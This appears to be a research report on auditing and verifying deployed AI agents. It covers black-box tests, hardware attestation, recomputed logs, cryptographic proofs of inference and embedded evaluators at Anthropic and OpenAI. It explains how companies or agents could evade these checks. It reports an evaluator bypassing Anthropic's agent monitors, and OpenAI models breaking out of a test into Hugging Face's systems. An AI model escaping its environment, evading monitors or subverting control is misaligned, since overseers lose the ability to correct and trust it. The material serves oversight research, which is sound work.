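An auditor can also use independent knowledge of the task to judge whether answers are plausible. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove that this fails if the company knows what the auditor will consider plausible. Some set of answers must be both plausible and fair, or the auditor could have judged the company unfair without an audit. The company can then submit that set.

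The auditor therefore needs private data, such as cases with verified outcomes that the company has never seen. If the company's answers are wrong more often than a good model's would be, it may have altered them to look fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this with employment records and photographs of celebrities, and found that companies could still hide disparities of 10 to 20 percentage points. Auditing as many as 5,000 cases eliminated the hidden disparity in only one of four settings, where the model judged whether a person in a photo was smiling. Good models rarely get that wrong, so altered answers stand out, but on harder tasks the company can pass them off as honest mistakes.

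### Cherry-picked models

A company can also mislead an auditor with a model that treats everyone the same. Many models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases, so a company can choose the one whose mistakes suit it. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, distinguish between editing a finished model's parameters and training many reasonable models to pick the most convenient. By editing, they could reverse the decision for almost any individual in four standard datasets while keeping the model's overall error within 1 percent of the original's. What an auditor can detect depends on how much the company has to disclose:

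| What the auditor receives | Edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus the ability to send queries | Passes | Passes |
| The same, plus training data and code | Caught | Passes |
| The same, plus a plan filed before training | Caught | Caught |

Chou and colleagues assume that companies describe their work vaguely but do not fabricate documents, although Wirecard did so for years. Under that assumption, the table shows why approving a model is a weak safeguard if the company controls how the model is chosen. Our company could fine-tune 50 versions of its payment agent, find one that tends to wave through a favored contractor's invoices, and submit that version for approval. Every later test would correctly show that the approved model was running. To prevent this, the regulator would need to see the company's plan for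 training and selecting models before the work began.

### From one endpoint to 10,000 agents

A good match gives the regulator evidence of which model was running at the endpoint that answered, at the time it answered. Testing more endpoints is affordable. At the prices Mei and colleagues paid, auditing all 10,000 agents separately would cost no more than about $1,600 in API charges, and it would take several hundred hours or more of computing time on the auditor's own copy of the model. A 1 percent false alarm rate would implicate 100 honest agents, so the regulator would have to retest them.

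Good matches don't establish *coverage*, because they provide no evidence about agents that the company leaves off its list. The agents that move money have no outside users, so the company would have to pass the regulator's questions to them and would know when it was being tested. Matches also provide no evidence of *effectiveness*.

The tests could provide more evidence about *duration* if auditors ran them on old answers. The method in *API-TAIL* works on ordinary requests and needs only the request and the returned text, so an auditor could apply it to conversations that customers saved months before the audit. The company could not have treated those customers as inspectors. But the auditor would need the full input the agent received, including the system prompt and any documents it looked up, and the company usually holds those.

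## What can hardware attestation prove about a running AI system?

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement identifying the code a machine has loaded, using a key that the company running the machine cannot read or copy. An auditor can then check filters, prompts and permissions without relying on the company's logs. These barely show in an agent's ordinary answers, which a black-box test uses to infer which model wrote them.

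### How a machine reports what it has loaded

Attestation begins with a hash, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file it came from. As the machine starts, protected hardware hashes each piece of software before it runs and adds the result to a register, a small memory slot. Software cannot overwrite the register. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

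The final value, called the measurement, therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. A machine that loads a different filter gets a different measurement, and it can't return to the approved one without restarting.

AI systems that use attestation usually run in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator can't read or change its memory. The chip signs the enclave's measurement with a private key that never leaves the hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The auditor sends a new random number, called a nonce, with each request, and the chip includes it in what it signs so that the company can't reuse an old statement.

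*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture that divides attestation among three parties. The attester is the machine that reports the measurement, the verifier compares the measurement with approved values, and the relying party acts on the result. For the company with 10,000 agents, an auditor could be the verifier and a bank or regulator the relying party. An ordinary log lacks this separation because the software that does the work also records it.

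### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement covers only what someone chose to hash. For an AI agent, each omission leaves room for a particular swap:

| Unmeasured part | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Load a copy fine-tuned to drop its refusals |
| System prompt | Tell the agent to split large payments so that none needs a second approval |
| Filters | Raise the threshold for blocking an output |
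| Tools and permissions | Let the agent pay accounts that nobody has checked |
| Routing | Pass difficult requests to a different model |

Sokolov notes that measuring the model itself, rather than the software that starts the machine, takes engineering work that not all deployments include. Without that work, a company could truthfully attest to an approved operating system while running altered weights on it.

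Every edit to a prompt changes its hash, so the company could put its fixed safety instructions in the measured part and record each day's task instructions separately. But the regulator would then have to check that the task instructions didn't undo the safety ones.

The model may also run on someone else's machine. If an agent in an enclave sends its requests to a model provider, the measurement covers the code that calls the model but not the model itself. A company that rents its agents could attest to its own prompts, filters and permissions, but only the provider could attest to the weights.

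### One payment, step by step

Suppose agent 4,127 is one of the 300 that move money. It runs in an enclave on the company's own servers, and the regulator has approved a measurement that covers its weights, safety instructions, filters and permissions. The company's bank has agreed to require an attestation for every payment above $10,000. The agent then receives an invoice for $40,000.

1. The agent decides to pay and contacts the bank, which replies with a nonce.
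2. The code in the enclave computes a hash of the invoice, the payment instruction and the nonce.
3. The chip signs a statement containing this hash and the enclave's measurement.
4. The auditor's verification software, running at the bank, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the measurement is on the approved list and that the hash matches this payment and this nonce.
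5. If every check succeeds, the bank pays and keeps the statement for the regulator.

If the company loaded altered weights, their measurement would not be on the list. If it reused yesterday's statement, the statement would contain yesterday's nonce. If it changed the account number in a valid statement, the hash would no longer match. Sokolov tried all three kinds of cheating on a simulated security chip, and a simple verifier rejected each one. Because the experiment used a software chip and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash, it shows that the steps work together but not that real hardware would withstand an attack.

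The hash has to include the payment. If the auditor only asked for agent 4,127's measurement once an hour, the company could answer from a compliant machine and do the work on another, and ten seconds would be more than enough time to switch. When the statement is tied to the payment, the attested machine must produce that payment itself, so the company can't switch machines between the check and the work.

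### A test score tied to one model

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use enclaves to link a safety test result to the exact model tested. They assume that the company won't show the auditor its weights and that the auditor won't show the company the test questions.

The enclave creates an encryption key and attests to it. The company encrypts its model with this key, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions with it, so only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a signed statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. This statement goes into a public log. When the company later offers the model to users from an enclave, that enclave loads only a model whose hash matches the one in the log. Each answer can carry a statement linking it to the model and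 its score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPUs, the chips that usually run AI models. They gave a small Llama model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and 202 on a GPU. The price per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 with the enclave, $2.61 without it, and $0.12 on the GPU. They give the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the price without the enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. Most of that gap comes from the missing GPU, since the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

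Newer hardware has nearly closed the gap with ordinary computing. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a throughput loss of only 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips, although standard software not tuned for confidential computing lost 30 to 40 percent. They work for a vendor in this field, but they compared performance with confidential computing on and off on the same machine.

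The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed copy. It scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9 percent for the full model. Their protocol lets a company test the compressed copy but run the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was derived from it. A regulator should be wary of this option because the agents would then be using a model that wasn't the one tested. The two versions gave toxic answers at similar rates (2.4 and 2.6 percent), but that is little evidence of whether either would refuse to forge a safety record.

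### Proof that a filter ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest to a safeguard instead of a model. They consider a developer who claims that an agent uses a certain public filter but wants to keep the agent secret. The developer puts the filter in a wrapper program that handles everything entering and leaving the agent, including its calls to tools. The enclave measures the wrapper, then loads the private agent inside it. Every answer can come with a signed statement, which a user checks against the wrapper's published code.

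The researchers tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, again on Amazon's enclaves. Answers took about 34 percent longer on average. Producing a statement took 100 milliseconds and checking one took 5. If all 10,000 of the company's agents produced one an hour, an auditor could check a day's worth in about 20 minutes of computing. The machine cost only 19 cents an hour, though that was 18.5 times as much as the cheapest one that could run the agent.

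To test the checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the filter's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100, and the agent's answer in 100. The checks caught all 210 changes. In these trials, the researchers did not attack the hardware or try to get harmful text past the filter.

They warn against interpreting or advertising the system as proof of safety. One of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of unsafe content in their tests, and 41 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can practice against it until something gets through. Since the enclave doesn't measure the agent, an agent that can run commands inside it might bypass the wrapper. Limiting the private part to written prompts would reduce that risk.

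The experiment also ran both the agent's main model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard on outside services. The signed statement showed that the wrapper had sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard, but not which model replied. Such a service may not run the model it advertises, so a regulator would want the filter's weights inside the enclave.

### Recomputing a sample of the logs

An auditor with a copy of the approved weights can check a model's outputs without special hardware. The company logs each input and output, along with the seed, a number that determines the random choices the model makes while writing. The auditor reruns a sample of the inputs with the same seeds and checks whether the approved model produces the same tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this despite small rounding differences between machines.

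At each point in an answer, the model gives every possible token i a score s(i). The software adds noise g(i), which the seed determines, multiplied by the temperature T. It then picks the token with the highest total. The auditor repeats this calculation and measures how far the logged token falls short of the best one:

gap = [s(best) + T·g(best)] − [s(logged) + T·g(logged)]

If the best token has a total of 5.30, rounding could explain a logged token with a total of 5.29, but one with a total of 2.10 probably came from a different model or different settings. In tests on three models, more than 98 percent of tokens from honest runs matched exactly.

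Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a heavily quantized copy from the original almost perfectly by averaging the gap over 300 tokens. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Checking is three to five times faster than generating, because the auditor already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel. An auditor who checked 1 percent of the company's outputs would need about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the computing power the company used to generate all of them.

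The main experiments covered quantization, wrong settings and software bugs, but not models fine-tuned to stop refusing. Such a model might differ noticeably from the approved one in only one answer in 1,000. An auditor who recomputed that answer with the approved model would easily see the difference, because the approved model would refuse where the logged answer is a forged record. But the auditor would need a random sample of about 3,000 answers for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such answer.

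A dishonest company could also run the approved model over each day's inputs at night and file those outputs as its log, and every token would match. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the logged outputs with outside evidence, such as the emails suppliers received and the payments the bank made. An honest company can also fail the check. For one of the three models, a common software package produced gaps as large as those from a real change in settings, so the approved configuration has to specify the software as well as the weights.

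### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A company can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produce that output from that input. The proof system expresses the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and tests them at random points, which almost certainly exposes any false step. The auditor can check the proof without the weights or a trusted chip. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

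Until recently such proofs were far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a system from 2024 would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token exchange with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as the model takes to process the exchange. If the company's agents handled a million such exchanges a day, proving all of them would cost $64,000 a day. Proving a random 1 percent would cost $640 a day and keep about 11 GPUs busy.

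Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. The company must also run a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies between machines. In one model, the whole-number version had the same top choice for the next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. For two other models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge exam.

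Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens a second on one GPU for a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof confirms only the one token that follows a passage of text, but an optional mode checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. One commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial model services, would remove that limit by applying a new mask to the weights in every proof.

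Another way to reduce the work is to prove only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divided a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 chunks and proved five of them: the two that touch the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random. The single run took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in an unoptimized form. If one of the other 161 chunks is false, an auditor has a 3 in 161 chance of catching it, and would need 160 independent audits to have a 95 percent chance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further by opening only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older system needed 388 seconds to prove all of it for a 7-billion-parameter model.

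Partial proofs work only if the company can't predict which parts will be checked. Lim and Yong show that a company able to work out the sample from its own filing can keep altering the filing until the sample misses the false chunk. Each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds for a small model. An outside party therefore has to choose the sample after the company has filed, as nuclear inspectors do with the records in a sealed mailbox.

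Attestation currently suits the 300 agents that move money better than cryptographic proofs do. The proofs cover the model's calculation, while an enclave can also cover the filter, the permissions and the code that sends the payment. Proofs are more attractive where the regulator does not trust the hardware.

### Who holds the machine

Attestation replaces trust in the company with trust in the chip maker. A manufacturer that leaked its signing keys, or signed whatever a government asked it to, could make any configuration look approved. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can decide which result to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's enclave could then expose the model or the test questions.

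Physical access is a bigger problem. According to noze's article *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia's own documentation excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the scope of its protections. Researchers have published attacks that defeat protections of this kind. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider never touches them, and the provider has little to gain from helping it cheat. A company that owns its servers has both physical access and a motive to cheat. Attestation is therefore weakest for self-hosted agents, where regulators have the least other evidence.

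Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose enclosing AI chips together with a separate processor that monitors what the chips do. Tampering with the enclosure would leave visible traces that inspectors could look for later. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise argues that regulators should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than wait for hardware that makes tampering impossible. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on built-in protections until protected chips displace the rest at the leading AI developers. Adding protections to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker could detach them more easily.

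### Machines that nobody enrolled

Suppose the company enrolls 9,700 agents that pass every check but runs the 300 that move money on servers it doesn't disclose. The attestations are genuine, but they provide no evidence about those 300. More frequent checks would not help because the problem, as at Enron, is what the checks leave out.

A regulator can reverse the burden by having others accept only work that carries an attestation. In the example above, the bank would reject a large payment from an unenrolled agent. Inside the company, a server can enforce a similar rule by releasing passwords or decryption keys only to approved machines. noze describes such a design, which Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published in June 2025 and called "just a sketch" of their research.

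An unenrolled agent could get around such rules by making the decision and passing it to an enrolled agent to carry out, so the approved configuration has to restrict whose instructions an agent follows. The rules also work only where someone can refuse the action, as a bank can refuse a payment. An agent that forges safety records for the company's own files may never need anyone's permission.

The auditor can also turn to compute accounting and compare the attested work with the company's total computing use. Ansari reviews several sources for the total:

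- Cloud providers' billing records are available now, but each covers one provider and none covers servers the company owns.
- Power meters can reveal a large undeclared site, but can't reliably tell AI from other heavy computing.
- Nvidia's H100 chips already count their operations, but the counters are for debugging and an operator could interfere with them. Tamper-resistant ones would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more to spread.

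Even accurate totals may miss a small group. The 300 agents are 3 percent of the workforce, so if idle time and failed jobs normally leave 5 percent of computing unexplained, their computing could fall within that margin. The comparison is better at exposing an undeclared data center than a team of this size.

Petrie and Aarne describe a stronger remedy in which chips need a license that expires regularly, and the issuer renews it only after auditors receive evidence about how the chips were used. An unenrolled machine would then stop working. The scheme requires chip makers to cooperate, and it gives the license issuer the power to shut down an honest company.

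### What companies can use in late 2026

Google Cloud already rents out confidential machines with H100 chips, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) describes. A company that runs an open-weight model on such machines could start attesting to the model now, though someone would have to build a way to measure its weights, prompts and permissions.

A company that rents agents from a major provider has fewer options. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that none offered attested answers through its model service. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions, not missing technology. Anthropic and Google sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own servers can detect changes, but outsiders cannot use those signatures to verify which model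 ran. In practice, customers are left with logs, and according to noze, Amazon's model service records requests and answers only if the customer turns logging on.

Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail are still prototypes. In September 2026 Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs needed roughly five to ten more years of research. Sable and FlashProve appeared two months later, and they are fast enough that this estimate looks too pessimistic for audits that prove only a sample of answers. Sable's code is public, so an auditor of an open-weight model could try it today. Ansari also concluded that none of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict running AI systems was adequate against a government that operates the machines itself, and that conclusion has held up better than the estimate.

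## Do evaluators placed inside a company learn more than visiting auditors?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. The evaluator might come across machines that the company never enrolled in remote attestation, which reveals nothing about unenrolled machines. Because the evaluator is already on site, the company may also get no notice of a check.

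Several AI companies began admitting embedded evaluators in 2026, and the first results suggest that these evaluators find things outsiders miss. But the companies choose the evaluators, decide how much they see, and can remove parts of what they write.

### Nuclear plants and large banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Both examples appear in Charnock, Williams and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research group GovAI.

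By 2010, NRC inspectors had found that the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska was not ready for a major flood. The operator disputed this but strengthened its defenses, and the Missouri River flooded the site in 2011. Visiting specialists also inspect plants, so findings like this one can't be credited to resident inspectors alone.

Resident inspectors have also missed serious problems at their own plants. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the coolant. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC should have found the corrosion. Inspectors knew that air filters at the plant kept clogging, but did not recognize this as a sign of the problem.

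Bank examiners have a similar record. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when one of the bank's offices lost at least $6.2 billion on derivatives in 2012. A Senate subcommittee's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that examiners had told that office in 2010 to document its investment decisions, then failed to make sure it did. When the bank stopped sending some of the office's reports in early 2012, the examiners did not notice. At Wells Fargo, whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, the OCC's own review in 2017 found that examiners had known since January 2010 of about 700 employee complaints about gaming of sales incentives but did not press the bank to find the cause.

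In these cases the people on site had a warning and did too little about it, possibly in part because they were close to the organizations they were evaluating. David Beim, a finance professor, interviewed supervisors for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the financial crisis. In his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), one of them recalled seeing examiners captured within three weeks of starting at a bank. Others described a culture in which they avoided contradicting their bosses, so some of the pressure came from inside their own institution.

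Regulators try to limit these ties. The NRC rotates its residents between plants, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Nobody has randomly assigned residents to some plants and visitors to others, so the evidence that residents find more consists of individual cases.

### Three weeks inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined the AI company Anthropic from both outside and inside. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on company documents, written answers and staff interviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a later Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that outside reviewers can expose a weak argument.

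An evaluator inside a company can discover that an assumption everyone relied on is wrong. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing one setting on a machine removed the label, so the agent was no longer monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

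The evaluator also found that the monitors missed subagents, helpers an agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. Simple tricks in the text the monitors read could also fool them, even after a warning about the attack.

The first two findings are failures of coverage. If the company with 10,000 agents had the same flaw, its logs could omit 300 agents and still be accurate for the rest. A reviewer working from the company's documents would probably have repeated its belief that it monitored everything. However, this was a single evaluator examining only some of the monitoring at a company that had agreed to the exercise.

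Evaluators inside a company can also get more material than they can read. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behavior. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, and they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. At ten seconds an entry, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 83 weeks to read the message board alone.

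The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which used roughly $400,000 in API credits and were often unreliable. An evaluator who depends on such agents has to check samples of their work by hand. If the agents run on the host company's own service, the evaluator also has to trust the company to supply the model it names.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges 2026). He wanted them to verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access on September 12.

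Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which both have less access and narrower rights to publish.

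On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its terms appear in Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares three of the arrangements.

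| Evaluator and host | Access and scope | Length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people, to assess risks | Ongoing | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for six people, to look for attempts to subvert control | Four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
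| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts, to judge how good the tests are | Six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

METR will also look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will choose its own priorities within the agreed access, and has tentatively agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

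Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes it, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027.

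### Redactions, delays and conversations

A right to publish is worth less if the company can remove the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) gave its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

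For that assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. Readers can therefore tell how much to take on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Amodei's September proposal was narrower, allowing redactions only for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and information other parties had shared in confidence, although "commercial sensitivity" could cover a great deal.

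OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before they become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit. But if a company has been running a forbidden configuration, the delay lets it restore the approved one before the public or its customers can ask questions.

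Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can publish that fact and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of gossip. But employees helped expose Uber's false app, and under this rule a company could keep a similar account out of an evaluator's report unless the evaluator found other evidence.

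Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which are the systems the public knows least about. But its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over management will read them.

### What the evaluators ask for

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
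|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, agents' security controls and permissions, alignment of models | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of comparable employees |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, continuously | Continuously |
| When do assessments happen? | When the developer wishes, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
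| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four before the work starts |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a bare statement, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

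They would later add government as a last resort, for cases where the company's own oversight fails. They also acknowledge that an unannounced assessment gives a truer picture of normal conditions, but companies need time to vet visitors and prepare devices for them. A continuous presence removes much of this difficulty because the company vets the evaluators only once.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, is mostly about protecting evaluators from the companies that host them. Its five conditions are independence, a range of evaluators with different views, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged employees. An evaluator should not be owned by an AI company or have other significant business with one. The letter also calls for funding that would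 continue after an unflattering report, an idea the GovAI paper does not develop.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Its pilot at OpenAI therefore examines four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert control, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

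The fourth claim supports the others, because if a model can plan without leaving readable reasoning, clean transcripts are much weaker evidence that it never tried anything. Stating the claims in advance also makes it harder for an evaluator to spend four months inside the company and publish only general impressions.

All three proposals include deep access, but each could fail in a different way. A company could meet all of the open letter's conditions while a well-protected evaluator tested something unimportant. Apollo's claims don't cover permissions, so they could all be true of a model whose owner had given it dangerous ones. GovAI's design does cover permissions, but it involves so much work that a team of six evaluators would have to choose which parts to do.

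### Can an embedded evaluator confirm the configuration?

None of the published terms assigns evaluators to confirm which configuration each internal agent is running. The evaluators mostly ask whether models behave well and monitors work, which are questions of *effectiveness*. Charnock and colleagues come closest to addressing *identity* and *coverage*. They would let evaluators send activity through the live monitoring system, review agents' permissions and the records of changes to them, and find out what share of activity is unmonitored.

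METR's employee-like access at Anthropic might allow such a check. The OpenAI agreements would make it difficult, because OpenAI chooses which models and records the evaluators see.

Suppose the company with 10,000 agents hosted six evaluators with full access. If each evaluator checked ten randomly chosen agents a day, the team would check 300 in a five-day week and would very likely catch a company that had altered 1 percent of its agents. They could also choose when to check, including at night. For each agent, they could request a remote attestation from the machine using their own nonce, instead of reading a settings page that the company could edit.

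The evaluators could also look for agents missing from the list. An evaluator inside the company can compare invoices for rented servers with the company's roster, ask an engineer why two figures differ, or hear about a team that nobody had mentioned.

The security rules that protect the host could undermine these checks, however. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use company devices, and that the company log their activity and tag their test traffic to filter out false alarms. These measures are reasonable where a leaked file could contain a model's weights, but they also reveal to the company which agent an evaluator is about to examine. Uber needed that kind of information to show inspectors a false app. To avoid this, evaluators could draw their samples on their own devices, or request records for a whole group of agents and examine only some of them.

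Evaluators with the same access as employees also can't see every agent if no employee can, perhaps because each team runs its own. All the 2026 agreements are with companies that develop AI models. A bank or contractor that only uses 10,000 agents has no comparable arrangement, and its evaluators would need to understand payments at least as well as models.

### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. The factories chose and paid these auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 plants.

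About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. The regulator assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Separate teams measured pollution again at a random sample of plants to check the auditor's readings.
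4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they were genuine. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not just from the character of the auditors.

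The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mostly because the dirtiest plants reduced their emissions. Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their true readings.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also tested visiting auditors, not residents. But its result applies to any auditor whose next job depends on the company it audits, as Arthur Andersen's and EY's did.

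### Evaluators whom the company admits

AI evaluators have dealt with part of this problem by refusing fees. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if a host company ended the arrangement. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

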